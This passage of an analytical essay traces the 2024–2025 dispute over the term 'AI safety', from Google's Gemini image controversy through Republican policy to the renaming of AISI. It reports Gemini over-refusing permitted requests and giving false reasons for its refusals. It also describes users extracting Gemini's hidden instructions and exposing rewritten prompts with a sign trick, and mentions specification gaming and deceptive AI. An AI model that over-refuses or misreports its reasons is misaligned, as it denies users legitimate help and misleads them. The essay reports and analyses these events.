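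The physics cannot support the conclusion, because even if the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, this would not make such a civilisation good or show that humans would have a place in it. But the movement was popular among engineers and investors who found talk of extinction gloomy or self-important, and Andreessen added "e/acc" to his Twitter profile. Accelerationists used "decels" as a hostile label for people who wanted to slow AI down, and "doomers" for those who warned of catastrophe. They mainly opposed effective altruists who wanted to slow the most powerful systems, and they understood quite well what those people were afraid of.

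## The Gemini images and the dispute over the word "safety", 2024

In early February 2024 Google gave Gemini, its rival to ChatGPT, the ability to make pictures of people. Within three weeks users were sharing the results on X, formerly Twitter. When they asked for America's founding fathers, Vikings, popes and German soldiers of 1943, Gemini drew Black, Asian and Native American people, some of them in Nazi uniform. It often refused to draw white people. The New York Post ran the story on its front page, and House Republicans shared the page with the caption "Joe Biden's America", according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*. On February 22 Google switched off Gemini's ability to make pictures of people.

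Conservatives had been complaining about ChatGPT for a year, but much of their evidence required readers to compare pairs of answers. With Gemini's image of a Black Nazi, anyone could see the error immediately. The argument soon spread from Google's images to the phrase "AI safety", because technology companies had been using the word "safety" for the kind of adjustment that led to such images.

### What happened to a request

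Image generators learn from existing pictures and reproduce the stereotypes in them. The Australian Academy of the Humanities cites a finding that DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, drew white men 97% of the time when asked for a "CEO" or "director". A company can try to fix this by collecting more varied pictures, which is slow and expensive, or by changing the user's request before it reaches the image model. Google chose to change requests, which was cheaper. OpenAI had done the same when ChatGPT first offered DALL-E 3, adding gender and racial diversity to Platformer's requests.

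What is known about Gemini's method comes mostly from outsiders. A user reportedly got Gemini to reveal its instructions, which told it to add terms for different genders and ethnicities whenever a request for people left them out. Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund who also runs the newsletter Pirate Wires, described the rest in *Google's Culture of Fear*, based on interviews with unnamed employees. If both accounts are right, a request for an auto mechanic went through roughly these steps:

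1. The chat model recognised that the user wanted a picture and passed the request to a smaller language model, whose only job was to rewrite it.
2. The smaller model added the missing terms. One auto mechanic became several, such as an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls and an African American woman holding a wrench.
3. The image model checked the new requests against rules on subjects such as self-harm, children and real people, and then drew the pictures.
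4. It checked the finished pictures against the same rules, and Gemini showed them to the user, who never saw the rewritten request.

Solana says that the smaller model had learned its job from examples written by another model, which was following pages of Google's diversity instructions.

This does little harm when the request is for a mechanic, and may even be an improvement, since mechanics can be of any ethnicity. But the same steps applied to requests for medieval kings. Some users exposed the hidden words by ending a request with "with a sign that says". Gemini added its extra terms after that phrase, and the image model painted them on the sign. In one reported example, Gemini added "black african" to a request for a historically accurate medieval English king.

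Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* describes a test in which ImageFX, another Google tool, produced historically accurate pictures. ImageFX used the same image model as Gemini, Imagen 2, but without Gemini's prompt rewriting. The fault was therefore in what Google had built around the model.

### Google's explanation, and what it left out

The day after the pause, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases that "should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, so it misclassified harmless requests as sensitive and refused them. These causes would explain both the Vikings and the refusals. Raghavan said Google had never wanted Gemini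 to refuse to draw any group.

The first part is believable, because Google had nothing to gain from generating images of Black Nazis and it openly defended the general aim. Jack Krawczyk, who led work on the product, said Google designed its image generator to reflect its users around the world and would keep doing so for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog. BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'* quotes him, calls the aim laudable, and objects only to applying it where it produced inaccurate pictures.

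The second part is less convincing, because excessive caution can explain why Gemini refused requests but not why the refusals were so concentrated on requests for white people. *Google's Woke Gemini AI Underscores Threat of Big Tech Information Gatekeepers*, published by the conservative Daily Signal, describes a test in which its writer asked for racially diverse Zulu warriors. Gemini drew only Black people, and its reply cited a lack of examples of any other kind. A rule that simply added variety would have changed the Zulus as well as the Vikings. This was only one person's test, but it suggests that Gemini had somehow learned to vary some groups but not others.

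Solana's sources also said that the team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch. One estimated that about half the engineering hours went into diversity. These claims may not be reliable, because the sources were unnamed employees of a company in crisis and Solana was a longstanding critic of content moderation. If the sources were right, Raghavan's account left out the most important fact, that Google knew about the problem and launched anyway.

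The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about human extinction, had similar doubts. In his view, anyone who adds ethnicities to every request should be able to predict what will happen to a request for Vikings. He also noted that Google justified the range of people by pointing to its worldwide audience, although Gemini had each user's approximate location and could have used it. He guessed that Google had partly failed to foresee the pictures and partly failed to foresee the reaction to them.

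Some former employees blamed the company's culture. Hot Air's *Former Google Insiders* (2024), a conservative commentary, quotes one of them, Shaun Maguire, calling the pictures "a symptom of a larger cultural phenomenon". Such testimony can't show how the software worked, but it may help explain why nobody stopped the launch. Dave Willner, who had run trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that Google probably hadn't given its staff the resources to do the job properly in the time available. Both explanations may be true, since a team in a hurry tests for the mistakes it is already worried about, and Google's team seems to have worried much more about showing too many white people than about showing too few.

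### "Never", even to stop a nuclear war

Once the pictures were gone, critics turned to Gemini's text. Michigan Public (2024) reported that when asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini answered that this was difficult to say. Asked whether Hitler or Musk's tweeted memes had been worse for society, it replied that there was "no right or wrong answer". Business Insider's *Google has a new 'woke' AI problem with Gemini* (2024) reports, citing a list by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, that Gemini wouldn't promote meat or fossil fuels. When Business Insider tried these requests on February 27, Gemini planned a beef campaign, with a reminder about ethical concerns, but still refused to help advertise fossil fuels.

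Some of these examples are better evidence of political bias than others. Few people on the left would find it hard to compare Hitler with Elon Musk posting memes, so Gemini's answer looks like a general reluctance to judge. The fossil-fuel refusal is better evidence, particularly because ChatGPT had refused a similar request a year earlier. Mowshowitz tested whether Gemini would argue for a position and also for its opposite. He reported that it would defend the idea that rights come from a social contract but not the idea that they come from God. Google fixed some of the best-known answers within days, which made the complaints hard to check.

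Google's leaders accepted much of the criticism. Chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and promised changes to the company's structure and testing, in a memo published in Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024). Co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google didn't know why its model "leans left in many cases" and hadn't intended it to. He added that any chatbot, including Musk's Grok, would say things that seemed far left if people tested it deeply enough, according to Fortune (2024).

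The most famous answer concerned Caitlyn Jenner, a former Olympic champion and a transgender woman. The question, as reported in DT Next's *Gemini AI at heart of every Google product is extremely alarming*, was whether someone should misgender Jenner if that could stop a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini replied that misgendering her would "never" be acceptable, according to a report carried by Nordot. The question closely resembled the one about a racial slur and a bomb that ChatGPT had failed in 2023.

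Musk called Gemini's responses "extremely alarming" because Google planned to put the model into products that billions of people use. By his account, a senior Google executive told him a fix would take a few months, and he replied that nothing would really change until the people responsible were gone. His later argument that an AI might kill everyone to prevent misgendering probably came from this exchange.

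As with ChatGPT, a bad answer about what people may say doesn't show what an AI would do. But a second leading company had released a chatbot that failed this kind of question, even after a year of public ridicule. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, pointed out in *Has Google gone too woke?* that billions of dollars, larger models and a conservative backlash had not fixed the overactive guardrails he had mocked in December 2022.

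### Was this a failure of control?

Some people who worried about catastrophe thought the important problem was Google's loss of control over its own product, not Gemini's politics. Tom's Guide quotes Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, who called the incident a "major demonstration" of someone instructing a language model and getting results nobody had predicted. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini Anti-Whiteness Disaster Is a Cautionary Tale About... Gaming?* connects the incident to specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving what its designers wanted. Specification gaming is closely related to reward hacking, one of the problems that safety researchers had listed in 2016. The argument is that if Google couldn't get a chatbot to draw a Viking, it is unlikely to be able to control a system more intelligent than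 its own engineers.

The comparison to specification gaming is loose. In a typical case, the system finds a way to succeed that its designers overlooked. If the extracted instructions are genuine, Gemini more or less followed a bad rule that people at Google wrote.

Mowshowitz made a stronger version of the argument, based on how companies behave. Google had a reputation for holding products back until they were ready. Yet in a race with OpenAI and Microsoft, it released one that failed at simple requests from users who weren't trying to trick it. Any plan for controlling dangerous AI that relies on companies being careful has to allow for lapses like this. He was also troubled that Google's system changed users' prompts without telling them and that Gemini then gave false reasons for its refusals.

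Semafor's reporter, however, called the fault a "fixable, technical problem", and Mowshowitz suspected that he and one engineer could build a decent solution in a day. Before altering a request, their system would query the text model for how often each sort of person would appear in such a scene. The images could then show anyone as a mechanic, but would show an English king of 1300 as white. Willner also thought the problem was solvable, but expected it to take a lot of work.

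The objection succeeds against the claim that Gemini shows AI is uncontrollable. It is much weaker against Mowshowitz's point about companies, because a company that skips an easy fix looks more careless than one that fails at a hard one. But users could see Gemini's fault immediately and post about it, nobody was hurt, and Google could turn the feature off. Google might not have these advantages in a real catastrophe. The deceptive system Bowman described, which behaves well until it has a chance to succeed, would give its developers no such warning.

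### Who blurred the word?

On March 5, 2024, while people were still sharing Gemini's answers, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the White House on AI, held a public meeting. According to the agenda (NAIAC, 2024), its main purpose was to "examine the concept of 'AI safety'". *Findings Recommendations AI Safety* (NAIAC, 2024) records that several speakers called AI a "sociotechnical system". People who use this term mean that nobody can judge a technology's safety apart from the people and institutions around it, and they tend to favour a broad definition of safety.

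In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), Albergotti reported that one attendee worried the broad definition grouped content moderation, which is inherently political, with preventing bioweapons, which isn't. The attendee feared that "AI safety" would become synonymous with what conservatives called "woke AI". Albergotti asked several people how the term had come to cover so much, and they blamed one another.

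Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, denied that anyone had broadened the meaning of "AI safety". She said that academics and trust and safety teams had developed the subject first and defined it widely, and that Britain's new AI Safety Institute was trying to narrow it to technical problems with future systems. Her account fairly describes American government policy, as her Blueprint and Harris's London speech both show.

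Nelson's own earlier writing contradicts this account as a history of the research field. In July 2023, she and the philosopher Seth Lazar published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science*. They called AI safety a "young research program" whose prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and observed that companies were investing in it while cutting "trust and safety" teams. They argued for a broader field, which would have made little sense if it had always been broad. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting at Stanford that November, which Lazar helped organise to bring safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability. The need for such a meeting suggests that the two groups were still largely separate.

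The White House was also quite open about wanting a broader definition of AI safety. On the day of Harris's London speech, an official gave reporters a background note, reproduced in Bilbassy-Charters (2023), *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*. It listed "Defining AI Safety" as one of the speech's goals and acknowledged that many people wanted governments to focus overwhelmingly on catastrophic threats. Harris would argue for including bias, discrimination and misinformation as well.

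Nelson told Albergotti that the issues in the broad definition had some support in both parties, and mentioned young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers. That is a good political argument for a wide coalition. But Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, had also cited biased facial recognition and disinformation, which appealed less to conservatives.

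Solana accused people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" of confusing the terms on purpose because it helped them, and said they were good at navigating bureaucracies. The White House note supports the idea that someone broadened the definition deliberately, but not that they meant to confuse anyone, since both the note and the speech distinguished catastrophic harms from present-day ones and argued for dealing with both. Solana's own reporting on Google also complicates his accusation. Employees he interviewed said that a group called Responsible AI championed the diversity system, and they described Trust and Safety as pragmatic, so the team with "safety" in its name was apparently less enthusiastic about the system.

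Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people working on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and guessed that they were broadening every term for preventing extinction to kill the effort. He offered no document to support this, and at least one prominent advocate on present-day harms opposed such broadening. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, argued in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that people who cared about such harms should "resist the broad political banner". Chen feared that AI safety would reduce their demands to audits and reporting requirements, without addressing the surveillance and weak labour protections that he thought made AI profitable. He blamed politicians for joining the two sides, because governing means holding interest groups together.

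Chen's explanation fits the documents from 2023, but companies had linked the subjects earlier. In July 2022 OpenAI announced that DALL-E 2 would show more varied people when a request such as "firefighter" didn't specify race or gender. It described this precursor to the Gemini feature in a post titled *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, which also covered blocking uploads of realistic faces and improving content filters. OpenAI published the post on July 18, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* (2022), more than four months before ChatGPT came out and more than a year before Harris's speech.

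Mowshowitz thought accelerationists were systematically confusing AI ethics with preventing extinction, and doing it in bad faith. But he also said that the confusion was older than their movement and that companies had ordinary reasons for it. This second point is the stronger one, since it was natural for companies to carry the "safety" in "trust and safety" over to an image generator. The charge of bad faith has some support, because Andreessen put existential risk beside trust and safety in his list of enemies while knowing the difference.

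A few people on forums devoted to catastrophic risk blamed their own side for the confusion. One wrote that advocates had blurred the terms to gain political capital with the left, which was generally hostile to technology companies. He cited Biden's order and an introductory course that listed many left-wing concerns before AI takeover. He also claimed that safety staff at OpenAI had gained influence by treating protecting the company's brand and protecting humanity as the same job. Another writer replied that researchers can't run experiments on extinction, so they study small failures in present models and mention the large ones as their motivation. This explains, without assuming a political scheme, why a paper about rude chatbots might begin by discussing human extinction.

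The accusation against OpenAI's staff would be important if documented, but the writer gave no evidence for it. Biden's order did combine the subjects, though we can't tell from its text who asked for that. Bowman's 2022 guide is some evidence against the accusation, since it describes a community trying to stay out of contentious politics. Some advocates may have welcomed the broad label once governments had adopted it, but that wouldn't mean they invented it.

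### The search for another name

Yudkowsky and Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, both wanted to separate the subjects again. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly are different problems, so they need different names. Aguirre said people should be precise and say "deepfakes" if they are worried about deepfakes. He guessed that the word "safety" couldn't cover much more before people started adding other adjectives.

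People had already tried other names. Yudkowsky said he had given up on "AI safety" and preferred "AI alignment", meaning the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. But he complained that others had also taken over this term and used it for "systems that scold users". His half-serious replacement was the name Andreessen had noted, "AI notkilleveryoneism", which nobody could mistake for content moderation. One forum writer thought it too ridiculous to spread, and another used "AI existential safety" instead. Neither name was likely to replace "AI safety", which two governments had just used in the names of new institutes.

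Albergotti agreed with the separatists and compared AI safety to workplace safety. The American agency that protects workers from physical injury isn't also responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He thought that making one group responsible for every AI problem would expose all of its work to "toxic political discourse". The analogy works better for institutions than for engineering, because the same engineers may handle a model's answers about weapons and about race even if Congress assigns those subjects to different agencies.

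When the Gemini story broke, Mowshowitz warned that if people came to see restrictions on AI as woke, opponents would use this against all restrictions, including those meant to prevent extinction. He said he had seen someone make that mistake only once, but within days he wrote that the confusion was real and "terrible".

In June, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared the phrase to "election integrity", which everybody claims to support but defines differently. Axios reported that the right saw Gemini's images of the founding fathers as proof that the big companies' AI was politically correct and untrustworthy. It said that Musk had led an effort to redefine AI safety as removing the guardrails that keep chatbots from producing racist, antisemitic or otherwise offensive speech. He had repeated his complaint about teaching AI to lie in a May talk at the Milken Institute.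 Under Musk's definition, a company could make its AI safer by removing the kind of adjustment that OpenAI had announced as a safety improvement two years earlier.

The Axios article was a journalist's interpretation of the debate. It cited no poll or vote, and its main example on the right was Musk, who took catastrophic risk seriously. Some of the other disputes it covered had little to do with party politics. The head of the OpenAI team responsible for limiting harm from advanced AI had just left very publicly, amid complaints that the industry was putting products ahead of responsible development. Yann LeCun, a senior AI researcher at Meta, thought it was too early to worry about controlling superhuman machines when nobody had even a hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat.

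## Republican AI policy from the 2024 campaign to June 2025

In July 2024, a month after Axios called AI safety a partisan battlefield, Republicans promised in their presidential election platform to repeal Biden's "dangerous" 2023 order on AI. They said it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology" (Defense One, 2024). They would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

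The second reason had some basis. Biden's order had already led to guidance on how agencies should use AI in areas such as government benefits, and to a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes. A conservative could reasonably call these left-wing policies. But the order also required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models, and Republicans promised to repeal all of it without mentioning that requirement.

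Trump had made the same promise about the order at a rally in late 2023, a couple of months before Gemini's pictures appeared. At that rally he also pledged to ban the use of AI to censor Americans.

Some critics objected to Biden's use of executive power rather than to the order's politics. Adam Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that Biden had claimed "so much unilateral authority" instead of working with Congress. He thought this had politicised AI and ruined the chances of a bipartisan law. If he was right, the order would have caused a backlash even if it had not mentioned equity.

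### Cruz's letter about foreign agents

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, connected safety with censorship much more directly. On November 21, 2024, about two weeks after Trump's election, he wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit. GovAI and Britain's AI Safety Institute were holding a conference in San Francisco on "frontier AI safety frameworks", which are companies' plans for handling dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models. Cruz wanted the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent, which American law requires of people who do political work for foreign principals.

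In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz wrote that some "technocrats and academics" believed AI posed severe safety risks. He said they defined these risks as "disinformation", "bias and underrepresentation" and "risks to the environment", and therefore wanted standards that would let officials "censor disfavored code and AI-generated material". He described Biden's order as a plan to "determine what content Americans can see and share".

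Cruz's definition is misleading. The first work he cited for it was the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, written by a group under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That report covers all three subjects, but it also covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Cruz's letter doesn't mention that people in the field worry about a pandemic.

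Cruz also wrote that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", because it lists unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Much of his other evidence suggests a focus on catastrophic risk instead. He objected to the San Francisco conference, where the agenda included "risk thresholds" for advanced models, and to GovAI's apparent influence on a draft from NIST, the standards agency that housed the American AI Safety Institute (AISI). The draft, "Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models", dealt with dangers such as people using AI to develop weapons. Cruz was using complaints about bias and disinformation against people who worked on catastrophic risk.

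Cruz's stronger argument was about what government agencies do with their powers once they have them. He pointed to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress had set up to prevent disasters and which, in his view, had become a censor. Both houses voted unanimously to create CISA in 2018 to protect things like power grids and government networks. *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, which the Senate Commerce Committee published in autumn 2025, after Cruz had become its chairman, argues at length that CISA then began flagging Americans' social media posts about elections and pressing platforms to act on them.

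Someone who knows the difference between bioweapons and hate speech could still find this worrying. If officials stretched "critical infrastructure" to cover false claims about voting, their successors might stretch "AI safety" to cover a chatbot's answers about vaccines. NIST had published guidance for developers of generative AI that listed twelve risks, including both help with chemical and biological weapons and "harmful bias". In the letter, Cruz quoted the Commerce Department's description of this guidance, which mentioned "mis- and disinformation or hate speech".

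CISA's history is a good argument for limiting what an AI agency may do about lawful speech, but a weaker one against testing models for dangerous capabilities, because Congress could allow the tests and forbid the agency from interfering with lawful speech. The committee recommended something fairly close to this. It said that before passing any new AI regulation, Congress should stop federal AI programmes from "curtailing speech in the name of addressing so-called harms". The committee named AISI's renamed successor as one of those programmes, so the new name had not satisfied Cruz.

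Cruz had other motives that had little to do with speech. In the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he accused Europeans of trying to "hamstring" American AI development, and in the letter he warned that their policies would put the United States behind China. In July 2026 Rep. Lance Gooden, another Texas Republican, asked the Justice Department for a similar investigation. His office said he was worried about foreign propaganda and "foreign-linked nonprofits" weakening America's lead in AI. The statement relied on national security and competition, which shows that Republicans could allege foreign influence without claiming that AI safety was censorship.

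### The House Judiciary Committee writes to sixteen companies

On December 18, 2024, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report called *Censorship's Next Frontier*. They accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech and recommended keeping the government out of companies' decisions about misinformation and bias.

The day before, a different House group, a task force led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, had published a much longer report. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) describes 253 pages with 89 recommendations. Members of the two parties could evidently still work together on AI more than a year after the order that Thierer blamed for derailing their cooperation.

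In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, followed up by writing to sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, he asked for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression. He wanted to know whether the government had "coerced or colluded with" them.

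The letters were part of a larger investigation of social media. A House Judiciary Committee list shows subpoenas to Microsoft, TikTok, X and the video site Rumble in late February, about foreign censorship of Americans, and one to Alphabet on March 6, about its dealings with the Biden administration. The AI letters went out a week later. Jordan was asking AI companies much the same question he had been asking social media platforms. It was a legitimate question, because a government that can't ban an opinion shouldn't be able to get a chatbot company to suppress it quietly.

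Jordan wrote to the same sixteen companies that had signed the Biden White House's voluntary commitments on AI in 2023 and 2024. Musk's company, xAI, had not signed and did not receive a letter, so its omission need not have been a favour to an ally of the president. The signatories had promised, among other things, to test their models for biological and cyber risks before release and to do research on harmful bias. They were a natural place to start looking for government pressure on AI companies. Companies that had promised to test for biological risks were now being investigated over censorship, partly because the Biden administration had put safety testing and research on bias into one agreement.

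Conservatives outside Congress also sought AISI's files. On March 7, 2025, the Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, sent a public records request for documents from the institute and its research partners. The request covered documents from the Biden years that contained "misinformation", "disinformation", "malinformation" or "harmful bias", or that used "bias" in the same paragraph as a word such as "AI" or "model". It is evidence only of what the group suspected, but it suggests that the group saw AISI as a possible censor, although the institute was best known for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

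### Trump's January orders

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's policies, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its opening section criticizes border and climate policy, and DEI, which it says replaced merit with a "dangerous preferential hierarchy". It gives no separate reason for revoking the AI order. Because Biden's order had also amended a 2015 order on cyberattacks, Trump had to inform Congress in *House Document 119-28* that the national emergency declared in the 2015 order was still in effect.

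Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It says that to keep its lead, the United States must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". As Fortune (2025) noted, it doesn't name the policies that were holding AI back. It also doesn't define "engineered social agendas", but most readers could guess what the phrase meant after the Gemini affair.

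That phrase got much of the attention, but it appears only in the section on the order's purpose. The order worked as follows:

1. It made "global AI dominance" the country's policy and gave three aims for it: human flourishing, a competitive economy and national security.
2. It told three senior White House officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order.
3. They had to identify any action that was inconsistent with the new policy or an obstacle to it, and agencies then had to suspend, revise or cancel those actions where the law allowed.
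4. The same officials had 180 days to write an AI action plan, which they published in July.

The formal test in the third step was dominance, not ideological bias. Officials could cancel a rule on discrimination or bioweapons by arguing that it slowed American companies, but they could also keep the bioweapons work because national security was one of the policy's stated aims. The wording about bias showed what sort of policy Trump disliked, but it didn't determine what would happen to work on catastrophic risk.

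### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest statement of the new policy on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit was a successor to the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park, whose theme was AI safety, but the French hosts had dropped "safety" from the title. Vance told the audience that his subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. The quotations here are from the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

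He set out four aims, which a law firm's summary, Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), also lists. The administration would make American AI the world's gold standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free from ideological bias, and make sure that AI helped workers. Preventing catastrophes was not among them. Over the next quarter of an hour he objected to several things, and gave a reason for each:

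| What Vance objected to | His reason |
|---|---|
| Restricting AI development now | It would favour established companies and paralyse a promising technology |
| The EU's rules on online misinformation | Governments should not keep adults from reading opinions |
| The EU's privacy law | Small firms face endless legal costs or huge fines |
| Safety rules that big companies ask for | The rules may protect those companies rather than the public |
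| Image generators that made George Washington black | They advanced unpopular and "ahistorical social agendas" |

On this reading, Vance rejected each thing for its own reason. He also drew a distinction when discussing European internet law, saying that it was one thing to stop a predator from preying on a child online, and quite another to stop an adult from seeing "an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation". Anyone who thinks content moderation and catastrophic risk are different subjects could apply the same reasoning to AI, since stopping a terrorist from designing a virus is also very different from hiding an opinion.

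When Vance used the word "safety" about AI, he was usually dismissing it, as when he said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He never mentioned engineered pandemics or loss of control, so his audience didn't learn whether he thought these dangers were unreal, exaggerated, or real but less urgent than the race with China.

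Vance discussed AI safety and censorship closest together about nine minutes into the speech. He warned against "massive players" who would use AI to censor people or control their thoughts, then said the most aggressive demands for regulation often came from companies that already dominated the market. When such a company asks for safety regulations, he said, leaders should ask who would benefit. His next sentence was about governments, businesses and nonprofits that he said had pushed social agendas through AI, and he then brought up the black George Washington.

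He implied that the companies asking for safety rules shouldn't be trusted to define safety, because they are the ones that produced Gemini. That suspicion is reasonable when the evidence of danger comes only from the companies. But it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, and Bengio and many other academics who warned of catastrophe had no market position to protect. Someone who distrusts Google and fears a pandemic could support safety rules written by someone else.

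Near the end, Vance conceded that none of this meant that "all concerns about safety go out the window" (quoted in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle*, 2025), and added that "focus matters". He also promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse", and to keep adversaries from getting AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people".

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, was in Paris and found this encouraging. In *Emergency blog post*, he suggested that Vance might accept safety regulation if it was light, aimed only at the most extreme risks, and free of influence from big technology companies. He reached this view partly by elimination, since Vance had played down most other risks, and admitted that it required reading between the lines. Brundage also thought that security was in some ways "the new safety", because people in both parties wanted to stop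 China and Russia from stealing American models, and the word "security" lacked the bad reputation that "safety" had acquired in some circles.

Vance's supporters were less careful than he was to keep the subjects apart. The Daily Signal (2025) reported his concession on safety, but took his message to be that too much caution "stifles innovation and fuels ideological censorship". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* combined two objections in one phrase, describing the European approach he had rejected as "risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation. The speech is better described as a set of separate objections than as a confusion, but Vance put them so close together, and left catastrophic risk so vague, that his supporters could easily merge them.

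### AISI loses staff, and then its name

AISI survived the revocation of Biden's order, but in February none of its staff went to Paris with Vance, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. Planned layoffs at NIST then threatened much of the institute's staff, Fortune (2025) reported. The layoffs were part of government-wide cuts that mostly hit recently hired workers, and any young institute has many of those. Fortune also noted that Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's scientists and their AI work at his confirmation hearing. The threat to AISI's staff is therefore weak evidence that anyone in the administration was targeting catastrophic-risk research.

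A new research agreement that NIST sent out in early March is much better evidence that officials were treating the different kinds of safety as one thing. It went to members of the AISI Consortium, the companies, universities and nonprofits that worked with the institute. Drawing on a WIRED report, Smith (2025) writes in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

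The phrase "human flourishing" came from the Republican platform by way of Trump's January order. That order listed three aims, human flourishing, competitiveness and national security, but the new instruction, as Smith quotes it, left out national security.

Accounts differ on how drastic the change was. The trade publication Biometric Update wrote that NIST had told the scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Smith describes a narrower edit to a list of skills, which wouldn't stop anyone from testing a model's knowledge of viruses. Even in Smith's version, whoever edited the agreement deleted both "AI fairness" and "AI safety" and replaced them with a conservative concern about bias. An official who objected only to progressive ideas could have kept "AI safety" in the list.

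Smith objected that scientists can measure unfair treatment by AI systems, whatever a person's politics. The new agreement still called for research on bias, but only ideological bias.

In June, Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He said that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been used "under the guise of national security", and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. This misdescribed AISI, which had no power to regulate or censor anyone and whose tests were voluntary for companies. In August 2024, NIST announced that the institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to study how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published a test of a Claude model that covered biology, hacking, software development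 and how well the model's safeguards held up.

Lutnick had accused the institute of censorship, but the mandate he then gave CAISI kept much of this work. The center would make voluntary agreements with companies and lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign AI systems for backdoors and other security flaws, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

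### How Britain dropped the same word

Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, days after Vance's speech. The government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks from AI, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Fortune reported that the institute also gave up work on the spread of disinformation.

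The centre-left Labour government that made this change had no reason to join an American campaign against wokeness. It may have wanted to please Washington, since it had also just declined, like the United States, to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Whatever its motive, the government did roughly what Yudkowsky and Aguirre had recommended a year earlier. It separated catastrophic risk from disputes about speech by announcing what the institute would stop doing and what it would continue.

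The American government ended up with priorities similar to Britain's but explained the change very differently. British ministers presented theirs as a way to concentrate on the worst dangers, while Lutnick presented his as an end to censorship. His statement, read alone, suggested that the old institute had engaged in censorship. Researchers who tested models for bioweapons risks could keep the same jobs in either country, but only Lutnick implied that there had been something illegitimate about their work.

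### What ended and what continued

The clearest loss for work on catastrophic risk was companies' duty to report, which ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. Companies could still report voluntarily, but those with something to hide were less likely to do so. Republicans had objected to the order as a burden on innovation since their 2024 platform, and that objection is enough to explain the loss without any confusion about the word "safety".

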